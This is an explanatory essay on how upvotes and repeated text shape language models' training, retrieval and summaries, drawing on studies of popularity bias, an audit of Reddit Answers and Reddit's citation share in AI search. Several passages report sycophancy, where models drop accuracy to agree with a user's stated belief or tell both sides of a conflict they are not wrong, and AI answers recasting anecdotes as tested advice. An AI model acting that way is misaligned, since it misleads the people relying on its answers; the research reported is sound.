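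Votes were still useful to at least one major developer in 2025. Wang and colleagues compared two reward models in Alibaba's internal training process. Both learned from the company's own preference data, but one had learned from votes first. The researchers then used each to train a language model. Starting from votes raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding test, and from 70.3 to 71.4 on open questions. Language models graded the answers in these tests, so the gains do not directly measure accuracy.

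Leading developers disclose little about their preference data, so outsiders can't tell how much the models of 2026 learned from votes. Wang and colleagues write that developers increasingly use fixed rules to reward mathematics and code, and check facts against retrieved documents. The researchers consider reward models most necessary for subjective qualities, which can't be checked in these ways. If other developers work this way, votes probably influence a model's style and opinions more than its facts.

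### Popular because people repeat it

A model can also learn popular errors without votes, because training it to predict text teaches it what people tend to write, including false things they often repeat. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans raised this worry in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

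Larger models did not keep getting worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback, and much better after it. Preference training can therefore make a model less likely to imitate common errors if the people giving feedback recognize those errors.

The rice advice shows how popularity in text differs from popularity in votes. If a thousand websites repeat the advice, it appears in the training text a thousand times, even if nobody has voted on it, whereas a comment with a score of 60 appears only once unless other people copy it. A model could therefore still learn a common error if every vote were removed from the training process. Most recent research on popularity bias in models concerns repetition rather than votes.

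### Do models choose the more famous answer?

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of bias with multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers used these to build six versions of the question with different options. One version used random wrong options. In another, the "popular trap", all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. In a reverse version, all three were less popular.

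They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus several commercial and reasoning models. These are some of the accuracies on one set of questions, which require combining several facts:

| Model | Random wrong options | All more famous | One very famous, two moderately | All less famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
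| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | not tested | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | not tested | 64.6% |

The researchers concluded that popularity bias is widespread and does not shrink as models get larger. Their main evidence is the correlation between the popularity of the option a model chose and whether it was right. In the popular trap version, where the right option was always the least famous, this correlation averaged −0.86 for the open models and was between −0.82 and −0.89 for Qwen2.5 models of every size. But any model that made mistakes in this version would show a strong negative correlation, even if it ignored fame. For the same reason, the finding that 99.8% of the errors went to a more famous option is weak evidence of bias.

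Accuracy is more informative, but it gives weaker support. Making all the wrong options famous did not lower the accuracy of the four small models in the table. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. But all four models lost three to six points when one very famous option appeared with two moderately famous ones. Claude lost about six points and Gemini about seven in the popular trap, the clearest sign of a bias towards famous answers.

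Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were still affected. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. The researchers describe this 5.6-point drop as the smallest among the commercial and reasoning models, but with 874 questions, its difference from Gemini's 7.4-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Another measure, how often a model picked an option from the more famous half, is inconsistent with the commercial models' accuracies. Claude chose the right answer, which was always the least famous option, in 58.7% of the popular-trap questions. It could therefore have picked from the more famous half in at most 41.3% of them, but the reported figure is 50.5%. Either the measure differs from its description or some of the figures are wrong.

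In another version, "none of the above" was the right answer. Models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. The two least famous names must have received about 27% each, so most of the problem seems to be that models rarely reject every name, and a smaller part is that they favor the most famous one.

The researchers also propose a correction that reduces a model's preference for famous options. It raised accuracy by up to 54 percentage points, but that gain probably overstates its value for ordinary questions, because always choosing the least famous option would score 100% in the popular trap.

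### Where a model's sense of popularity comes from

Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers usually cannot count how often a name appears in it. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the names of people, places, organizations, artworks and products. For each type, they selected the 200 most common and 200 least common names from a larger sample. They then asked two OLMo models which name in a pair was more popular, and combined the answers into a ranking.

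The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with how often the names appeared in the training text:

| | All names | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Judgments of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The larger model's judgments followed the training text more closely in every group. The figures for all names are probably higher than they would be in a random sample, because the researchers chose names from the two extremes. Within each group the correlations are moderate at best.

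Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia's page views. The table supports this only indirectly, because it compares the judgments and the page views with the training text but not with each other. The researchers also did not retrain a model on altered text, which would test whether repetition causes the judgments. Repetition is still a plausible explanation, especially for rare names, where the models' judgments had some relation to the training text but page views had almost none.

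Both studies are about names, and a model that can identify famous names will not necessarily treat a popular false claim as true. Testing whether it does would require counting how often claims such as the rice advice appear in the training text, which Mozafari and colleagues leave to future work.

### Do models know which opinions get the most votes?

The most direct recent evidence on popularity in votes comes from Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes for their WildSCOPE dataset. They split the comments into single opinions, grouped similar ones, and added up the votes of the comments in each group. Then they asked models which of two opinions had more votes.

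In their replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues describe a check on the personal disputes in which GPT-4.1 chose the correct opinion from a pair 77.4% of the time. This fell to 71.2% when the question also stated what the user believed. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost more than a fifth of its advantage over chance. The opinions in each pair differed by at least ten votes, so near-ties do not explain the errors.

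The votes here measure popularity within a thread, which is affected by a comment's timing and position. An opinion's vote total also grows with the number of comments expressing it. A model that predicts these totals well has learned what Reddit's voters tend to reward, which may differ from what most people think.

The fall in accuracy is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Preference training is a plausible cause, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preference datasets reward a social form of sycophancy. It also found that when models were given each side of a moral conflict, they told both sides that they were not wrong in 48% of cases. But Mundada and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their result does not show that this training distorts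 a model's estimate of which views are common. A reviewer suggested that comparison, and Mundada and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable future work.

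## Which comments does an AI search system take from a ranked discussion?

In retrieval, unlike in training, the effect of votes depends on which threads and comments the system takes for each question. Reddit Answers, which Reddit launched in December 2024, is useful for studying this because it draws only on Reddit and lists its sources. It writes a few short sections of advice, with quotations that link to the original comments.

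Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers with questions based on real posts. They collected a year of posts from 20 subreddits about money, health, law, work and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were small, with a median of 210,000. Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the full posts, so a language model condensed each post into a short question without personal details. The researchers submitted the 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart. They then downloaded every thread the answers listed, 337,690 in all, with 14.68 million comments.

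### Which threads does it find?

The same question often led to different threads. Two runs of a question listed exactly the same threads in 41.8% of cases for the large subreddits and 24.6% for the small ones.

When the threads matched, the two answers were nearly identical in wording in 89.6% of cases for the large subreddits and 74.8% for the small ones. When the threads differed, this was true of only one of 8,657 pairs from the large subreddits. Goyal and colleagues conclude from this that retrieval causes nearly all the variation between runs. However, if the system had reused a stored answer, the threads and wording would also both have matched. The researchers write that the system answers each submission afresh, but they could observe it only from outside.

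"Nearly identical" here means a similarity above 0.99, which is a strict standard. The median similarity between two runs was about 0.9, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same large subreddits. Many answers therefore changed in wording and sources but stayed on the same subject. The researchers did not check how often the recommendation changed.

Votes already matter at the retrieval stage, where threads whose opening post had a higher score were easier to find. Each question came from a thread that was certainly relevant to it, and the system listed that thread for 35.7% of questions from large subreddits and 42.6% from small ones. A tenfold higher score was associated with an estimated 64% increase in the odds of retrieval in the large subreddits and 42% in the small ones.

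A typical answer used posts from about seven subreddits, and only about one in six retrieved posts came from the subreddit where someone originally asked the question. When that subreddit was small, roughly two-thirds of the posts came from larger ones. A question from r/PersonalFinanceNZ could therefore get an answer based on another country's tax rules. The audit may overstate this risk, because the condensed questions left out nationality unless it was essential.

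Better matches don't seem to explain why the system retrieves posts from other subreddits. In a sample of 589 questions, the retrieved posts had an average similarity to the question of 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the original post. That comparison favours the original post, because a model wrote the question from it. But retrieved posts from other subreddits also matched slightly less well than those from the question's own subreddit, and this comparison doesn't have that bias.

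### Comparing comments in the same thread

Suppose that the comments in AI answers have higher scores than other comments on Reddit. This could simply mean that the system finds busy threads, where even mediocre comments collect many votes. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared each comment only with others in its own thread, which share the same question, subreddit and audience. Their model is

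log-odds of selection = α + β₁ · score percentile + β₂ · top-level + β₃ · log(1 + depth) + β₄ · log(1 + words) + β₅ · log(1 + age) + …

- α has a separate value for each thread and absorbs everything its comments have in common.
- Score percentile is the comment's standing by score within the thread, from 0 to 1.
- Top-level is 1 if the comment replies directly to the post and 0 if it replies to another comment. Depth is the number of replies between them.
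- Age is the number of hours between the post and the comment.

The remaining terms cover features such as links and moderators' labels. A comment counts as selected if the answer quotes it or lists it as a source, and an answer that does one nearly always does the other.

If the system takes exactly one of two comments, A and B, from a thread, α cancels out:

P(A is the one) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

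Here a and b are the sums of the other terms for each comment. In the study, an increase of one standard deviation in score percentile multiplies the odds of selection by 2.88. If A is one standard deviation above B and otherwise alike, the chance that the system took A is 2.88/3.88, or 74%. At two standard deviations, the chance is 89%. If percentiles are spread evenly, two standard deviations cover a little more than half of the thread.

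### What the selected comments have in common

The raw differences are large:

| | Selected comments | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median score percentile | 0.91 | 0.45 among comments passed over |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours among comments passed over |
| Direct replies to the post | 92% | 53% of all comments |
| Score of zero or less | 0.53% | 5.1% of all comments |

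Score percentile had the strongest association with selection of any feature in the model. Late comments have less time to collect votes, and they also had lower odds of selection than earlier comments at the same score percentile. Comments that Reddit had flagged as controversial had 26% lower odds than similar comments without the flag. The system almost never took comments that moderators had marked as official, probably because many of these are notices about the rules.

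Among direct replies to a post, one standard deviation more in length multiplied the odds of selection by 1.77, but this makes up for only part of the effect of a low score. If the technician's comment in the wet-phone thread were one standard deviation longer than the rice comment but two standard deviations lower in score percentile, its odds of selection would be about a fifth of the rice comment's.

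Together with the early-vote experiments, these results suggest that if Reddit Answers uses scores, an annoyed first reader who downvotes a comment can also make it less likely to reach people who never open the thread.

Selection also varied with a comment's wording. An increase of one standard deviation in formality was associated with 49% higher odds of selection. The same increase in "experiential voice", a measure based on first-person words, the past tense, and words for feeling and perceiving, was associated with 21% lower odds. Reddit voters had similar preferences, which explains part of the pattern. After the researchers accounted for score, age and whether a comment was a direct reply, formality was still associated with 21% higher odds and experiential voice with 14% lower odds.

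An AI search system that prefers formal advice can leave out useful evidence. The comment "I left mine in rice and it died a month later" is informal and personal, but a report like this could make readers doubt the top comment.

### Does the system trust votes, or do voters and the system like the same answers?

The audit doesn't establish why the system selects high-scoring comments. The system may use the score directly, or it may take comments from the top of the page until it has enough. It may also select comments by their text alone and favor clear, direct answers, which tend to attract votes. In that case, removing the scores would change its selections little.

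Goyal and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Many replies lower in a thread respond to another commenter and don't address the original question, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only direct replies. The effect of score percentile barely changed, from 2.88 to 2.86.

They also estimated how strong unmeasured differences between comments would have to be to explain the results on wording. These differences would need to be about six times as strong as the measured differences in score, age and position to explain the result for experiential voice, and nearly three times as strong for formality. Both figures depend on an assumption about how the measured and unmeasured differences relate. The most obvious unmeasured difference is how well each comment answered the question.

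Reddit could determine whether scores affect which comments its AI search system takes by running the same questions with and without scores, keeping the threads and comment order fixed. It could test the effect of order by shuffling the comments and leaving the scores unchanged. Outsiders can't run either test on the live system, but they could have people rate the comments' relevance without seeing the votes and add those ratings to their statistical model.

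No one graded the AI answers for accuracy. The audit covers subreddits for advice and support, where many questions have no single right answer. It shows that a popular error has a good chance of getting into an answer once the system finds the thread, but not how often such errors appear.

### How one person's experience becomes advice

The system then rewrites what it has selected. Goyal and colleagues compared its answers to 1,000 of the questions with the comments those answers quoted. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the comments but 0.06% of those in the answers. The share was also low for two OpenAI models that had to search the web before answering the same questions, at 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9% for GPT-5.

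Some of this fall is harmless, because an AI system can report another person's experience without using "I", as in "one user's phone worked again after a night in rice". But that sentence is still in the past tense, and the measure of past-tense language also fell, from 2.7% to 0.9%. Many accounts of personal experience had probably turned into general advice or disappeared.

Rewriting a commenter's experience as an instruction makes the evidence look stronger than it is. "Leave it in rice overnight" sounds like a tested method, but the original comment, "I left it in rice overnight and it worked", describes one phone, which might have recovered without the rice. Readers can find the original account by opening the linked quotations, but the audit did not measure how many do.

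Some claims in the answers had no clear source at all. The researchers split answers into single claims and checked 2,000 of them against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it only listed, and the eight most similar comments from the retrieved threads that it had not used. Two automatic checkers gave very different results:

| | Share of claims without support |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts against a text | 28.8% |
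| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% |
| Both checkers | 8.7% |
| At least one checker | 31.1% |

Both checkers found the highest rate in finance. The true rate is uncertain because neither checker is reliable enough to serve as a standard. A claim that the comments don't support may still be true, but presenting it as users' experience gives readers the wrong reason to believe it.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice closely matched a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged that sarcastic forum posts had appeared in some answers. Google then limited its use of satire and of user-written content that could mislead people.

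The case mainly shows that the system failed to recognize a joke, though people often cite it as a warning about Reddit's votes. Google has not explained what part the comment's score played, if any. The system could have retrieved the comment because its words matched the question, and then treated it as serious.

The two failures need different remedies. A system that recognizes jokes would leave out the glue but could still recommend rice, because the people who recommend rice are serious. A system that ignores votes might avoid some popular errors but still present a joke with a score of 1 as advice. Votes don't reliably filter out jokes either, since the joke in the wet-phone thread outscores the technician's advice.

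To find out whether a system misreads jokes or relies on votes, a test could show it the same joke with a low and a high score, then do the same with a sincere but wrong answer. If the system repeats the joke as fact equally often at both scores, it is misreading the joke. If it repeats the wrong answer more often when the score is higher, it is relying on votes.

### How often do other systems cite Reddit?

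Reddit Answers has to use Reddit, while general search systems can choose from the whole web. Goyal and colleagues also gave the 1,000 questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, once letting them choose whether to search and once requiring it. Of 4,932 citations, only 18 (0.4%) pointed to Reddit. The models cited official and medical sites such as irs.gov, nhs.uk and mayoclinic.org much more often.

Marketing firms that track citations for companies wanting to appear in AI answers report larger shares. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) gave figures from one such firm, Profound, for September and October 2025: 6.3% of citations for Perplexity, an AI search engine, 2.3% for Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% for ChatGPT. In 2026 two other firms, Promptwatch and Brandlight, measured the share for ChatGPT before and after it fell sharply in August.

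Academic researchers have also found that Reddit receives a high share of citations. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States every day for 90 days. Reddit received 13% of the citations from Google's Gemini, while ChatGPT's model mostly cited the internet providers' own websites.

| Measured by | System | Questions | Period (2026) | Reddit's share of citations |
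|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, through the API | Advice and support | Summer | 0.4% |
| Chen and Koudas | Gemini, through the API | Home internet | 24 June to 21 September | 13% |
| Promptwatch | ChatGPT's consumer product | The prompts it tracks | 18 July to 7 August | 3.83% |
| Promptwatch | ChatGPT's consumer product | The prompts it tracks | 14 to 17 August | 0.52% |
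| Brandlight | ChatGPT's consumer product | Consumer goods, hotels, health insurance | 9 August | 1.94% |
| Brandlight | ChatGPT's consumer product | Consumer goods, hotels, health insurance | 16 August | 0.21% |

The differences come partly from the interface. Goyal and colleagues used OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, while the marketing firms record what people see in the consumer product. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues put 80 questions to both the API and ChatGPT's web version, 20 times each. For the newer of two models, the API cited only 13% of the pages and 24% of the sites that the web version had cited. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports even less overlap for a set of questions about social stereotypes. Of all the pages that either interface cited, the chat interface cited 72% and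 the API cited 31%, so they shared only about 3%.

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, found a similar gap for questions about mental health. ChatGPT's free product cited 641 different websites in English, while a smaller OpenAI model, used through the API as a stand-in, cited 21. Social networks, forums and video sites received 1.5% of the product's citations and none of the model's. OpenAI does not disclose which model runs the free product, so a difference between the models may explain part of the gap.

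The questions asked matter at least as much as the interface. Chen and Koudas also used an API, yet they found the highest share for Reddit. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a Gemini model about mental health through the API, social, forum and video sites together received 4.9% of its citations, compared with 13% for Reddit alone on home internet. The two teams used different Gemini models, but it makes sense that a system would cite customers about internet providers and health agencies about depression.

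Whether a model chooses to search also affects how often it cites Reddit. Given the choice, GPT-4o-mini searched for only 3.6% of the advice questions and GPT-5 for 20%. The totals that Goyal and colleagues report imply that Reddit received 11 of 762 citations (1.4%) when the models chose to search, but only 7 of 4,170 (0.2%) when they had to. The models may have chosen to search when Reddit had more useful content on the question, but 11 citations are too few to tell.

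Figures on how often AI systems cite Reddit may look comparable but measure different things. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, described data in which Reddit's citations in ChatGPT fell from nearly 60% to about 10% of sampled answers in 2025. This appears to be the share of answers that cite Reddit at least once, not Reddit's share of all citations. If every answer has ten citations and 60% of answers include one from Reddit, Reddit's share of citations is 6%.

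### The fall in August 2026

Reports of a sudden fall in ChatGPT's use of Reddit come from an analysis Promptwatch published on 18 August 2026. According to Promptwatch's *GEO and AI Search Data Reports*, the firm collects answers from the interfaces that ordinary users see. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's average share of ChatGPT citations fell by 86.4%, from 3.83% to 0.52%. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, a conversational form of search.

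Promptwatch warned that its data showed when the change happened but not why, and that a data collection fault was possible. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) makes such a fault less likely, because Reddit's citations in ChatGPT also fell in Brandlight's own sample, from 1,408 to 270 in a week, and Reddit's share of all ChatGPT citations fell by 89%. However, total ChatGPT citations in that sample rose by 64.5% in the same week, which suggests that ChatGPT had changed more than its treatment of Reddit. A new way of displaying sources could have affected both firms' data.

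The timing of Reddit's drop in ChatGPT citations doesn't point to a single cause. ChatGPT writes its own search queries before it answers, and *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Search Engine Journal) reports that the share of these queries limited to one website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day, on 8 August. Reddit's share of citations fell that day from nearly 4% to about 2.5%, but it fell more steeply six days later, when the share of such queries was stable. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, Willison (2026) looked for a new instruction to avoid Reddit and found none. He also noted that Promptwatch's figures cover only the prompts it tracks.

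ChatGPT still used Reddit after its citations to the site fell. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched a single subreddit and took six of its eight citations from there. Citations to other sources have fallen similarly. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that citations to major publishers dropped by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable.

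An earlier fall in Reddit's presence in ChatGPT's answers, in September 2025, may have had little to do with Reddit's quality. Kevin Indig, a search marketing adviser, suggested a technical cause, according to Search Engine Journal. Google had just removed a setting that let data companies fetch 100 search results at once, and Reddit threads often appeared far down those lists. If OpenAI bought results from such companies, Reddit could have disappeared from ChatGPT's answers as a result. Indig considered this likely but not certain.

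Citation shares also don't measure what models learned in training. Invezz's *Reddit stock is tumbling and ChatGPT may be to blame* (2025) reports that Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for training. A model can therefore repeat advice from Reddit without citing it. When ChatGPT does cite a thread, the link doesn't show whether the answer drew on the rice comment or the technician's. To find out whether ChatGPT or Google favours high-scoring comments, researchers would have to trace each claim to a comment and repeat the within-thread comparison.

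## Does a model follow the majority and drop minority views when it summarizes?

Suppose a search system has fetched 100 comments about wet phones. In 70, people recommend rice, in 20 they say rice does no good, and in 10 they warn that charging a wet phone can start a battery fire. The system could answer by repeating the most common advice, comparing the reasons behind each view, or reporting how opinions divide, so even a fair selection of comments can lead to a misleading summary.

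### Does repetition count as support?

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting sources. The researchers invented people, buildings and events so that the answers could not be in the models' training data. Each model read two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to pick one of the two values. The researchers then labelled the tables with sources and measured how far the labels shifted the probability of each answer.

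With one source on each side, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against a social media claim with extra support, in three different ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it, in percentage points | Which side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
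| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

The models responded mainly to how often the claim appeared, and much less to how many people supported it. The number of people should count for more, because a second person may know something the first does not, while repeating one person's statement adds no new evidence.

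The experiment suggests that forty Reddit comments advising rice would affect an AI answer more than one such comment with forty upvotes, even if the later comments all copied the first. Popularity figures also had some influence. All 13 models tended to side with newspapers that had larger circulations and social media accounts that had more followers. The models read these figures in the text, whereas they could know only from training how famous the options tested by Abdallah and colleagues were.

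Telling the models to judge each source's credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Extra training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The test was artificial in ways that could have affected the results. The models could not reason before answering, and the repeated tables were exact copies, whereas people on Reddit put the same advice in different words. Both values were also equally plausible, so the models chose the repeated value over one from a more credible source without having to contradict a known fact.

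Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested how false documents affect a model's answers in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. They asked Llama 3.3 to answer 200 questions that each had two correct answers because two people or things shared a name. For example, Michael Jordan's year of birth depends on whether the question is about the basketball player or the professor. Each correct answer had one supporting document, and the researchers added one to three documents that supported a false answer. A response counted as right only if it gave both correct answers and left out the false one. Accuracy fell by 46% as the number of false documents grew.

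A response listing all three answers would also have counted as wrong, so this large fall doesn't mean that the model took the majority's side. A second test had no false documents and two correct answers, one always supported by a single document and the other by up to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, which the researchers attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support.

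Conflicting documents can make a model less accurate than it is without any documents. On a set of questions with one correct answer each, GPT-4o-mini was right 31% of the time without documents and 21% of the time with them. Of the other two models, one did slightly better with the documents and the other did much better. All three became more accurate when separate copies of the model each read one document and then debated their answers, with Llama 3.3 rising from 27% to 43%. In this arrangement, one copy of the model can argue for a claim that appears in only one document.

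Some systems explicitly take a vote by working out an answer from each passage and keeping the most common one. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that this method fails if misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. Given the wet-phone comments, such a system would choose rice by 70 to 20.

Neither Schuster's team nor Wang's showed the models any votes, so their results don't establish how a model treats a comment's vote score. Follower counts are the closest substitute, but they measure the writer's popularity, not support for a particular claim. A direct test would show a model real comments with their real scores, ask it a question, then swap the scores and ask again. Including questions where the top-voted comment is wrong would show whether votes lead the model to wrong answers.

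Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may do better, but they aren't necessarily less biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias in models that judge other texts, including the effects of position and sentiment. After allowing for chance, the tests changed 8.7% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 9.7% of the verdicts by the median judge among five models from 2026. Judging differs from summarizing, so this is only indirect evidence.

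### Which opinions go missing?

On questions of opinion, the concern is more that a model leaves people out than that it picks the wrong side. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with ten public questions on subjects such as tariffs, health care and tipping. For each question, 300 Americans gave their opinions in their own words, and 18 models summarized them. A smaller model trained on thousands of human ratings then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

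All 18 models represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers picked opinions at random, which they report as a ratio of 34. The ratio is so large because the random gap is close to zero. On the human raters' five-point scale, a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points.

"Minority" also has an unusual meaning here. For questions with two sides, the researchers sorted the opinions by stance and labeled the tenth of each group whose texts were least like the others as minority opinions. An opinion therefore counted as a minority one if its argument was unusual, whether or not the position was popular. One person wrote that AI helps with fermenting kombucha, a detail that a good summary of how AI has changed people's lives could leave out.

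The researchers also tried a more natural definition of the minority, as people who said they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. Summaries represented this minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale) and by about 0.02 on how AI had changed respondents' lives. The two definitions picked out mostly different people, so the finding doesn't depend on one definition of a minority.

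A short summary cannot cover rare opinions as fully as common ones, so some gap is unavoidable. The study includes no human-written summaries of the same opinions, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from the models. The summaries were also scored by a model whose scores have a correlation of only about 0.5 with human ratings.

The writer's identity can also affect a summary. US agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and some now use AI to process the comments. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) added different names and occupations to 182 such comments and had eight models summarize every version, producing more than 106,000 summaries. Summaries of comments attributed to a street vendor kept less of the original meaning and used simpler language than summaries of the same comments attributed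 to a financial analyst. The writer's gender made no difference, and the effects of race were inconsistent.

With so many summaries, even a very small difference would be detectable, so a consistent effect need not be large. The models also summarized each comment separately, so the study tested the effect of who was speaking, not how many people agreed. Still, people on Reddit often mention their jobs. If a model preserves less of a street vendor's argument because of the speaker's job, it adds a bias that the votes did not contain.

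Opinions can also disappear before the model starts writing, when the system samples posts to summarize. In a 2026 study of Weibo, a large Chinese social media site, Liu and Zhang compared the emotions in all posts, in the posts that the AI system sampled, and in its summaries. The sample was more positive than the full set of posts, and the summaries were more positive still. Comparing only the summaries with the full set would not have shown how much of the shift came from sampling.

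The distinction affects the remedy, because better summary instructions cannot restore a warning that the model never received. If the wet-phone system passes only ten of the 100 comments to the model, choosing them at random will miss every battery warning 33% of the time, and choosing the ten with the highest scores could miss them all every time.

### Does it matter whose comments come first?

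Many systems pass comments to a model as one long text, so the comments have to be in some order. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of order with 25 sets of 90 tweets. Each set had 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. The researchers either shuffled the tweets or put all of one group's tweets first. They then measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. The table gives the difference between the most and least similar groups for four of the models:

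| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Primera | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

BART and Primera, two older summarization models, clearly favoured whichever group's tweets came first. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 and almost absent in Claude 3 Opus. Human-written summaries of the shuffled tweets showed no preference for early ones.

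The deliberation study also found no consistent effect of position when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions. Newer models may still have a position bias, though, because that test did not group similar opinions together. The older models treated shuffled tweets fairly evenly and showed bias only when one group's tweets came in a block.

Sorting by score can group similar comments together. If most voters believe rice will dry out a wet phone, the first fifty comments may all recommend it, with the objections and battery warnings further down. If a model favours early text, the popular view would then have an advantage beyond its greater number of comments. Early votes would also influence the summary through their effect on the ranking. A developer could check for this effect by having a model summarize the same comments several times in score order and several times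 in random order.

### Three summaries of the same thread

Here are three summaries that a model might write of the 100 wet-phone comments:

| Summary | What the reader would not know |
|---|---|
| "Users recommend leaving the phone in rice overnight." | That anyone disagrees, or that charging the phone could be dangerous |
| "Users are divided. Some recommend rice, while others say it does no good." | That rice has far more supporters, or that charging the phone could be dangerous |
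| "Of 100 comments, 70 recommend rice and 20 say it does no good. Another ten warn that charging a wet phone can start a battery fire." | Which side is right |

Nothing in the first two summaries is false, since some users do recommend rice and users do disagree. The first makes the majority look unanimous, and the second makes a lopsided discussion look even. Araújo (2026), in *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics*, describes these two distortions with simple formulas. If q is the majority's true share, a summary with false balance presents it as

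1/2 + c(q − 1/2)

where c is less than 1. A summary that exaggerates the majority instead raises its odds, q/(1 − q), to a power a that is greater than 1.

Among the 90 people who took a side on rice, 70 were in favour, so q is 78% and the odds are 3.5 to 1. With c = 0.35, the majority would look like 60%. With a = 2.5, the odds would become about 23 to 1, and the majority would look like 96%. These are two of the values Araújo uses for illustration. He did not fit them to any real model, so they show what each distortion does but not how large it usually is.

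Only the third summary describes the thread accurately, but if rice does no good, it still mostly supports bad advice. Summarizing opinions accurately therefore cannot correct a majority's error, but it can show readers that there is something to check.

### When is it right to leave out a rare view?

A summary has to leave some views out, or it would be as long as the thread. Some views are rare because they are off topic, jokes, or already refuted, and giving them equal space would mislead readers. If one person in 100 claims that phones dry faster under a full moon, readers lose nothing when the summary omits it.

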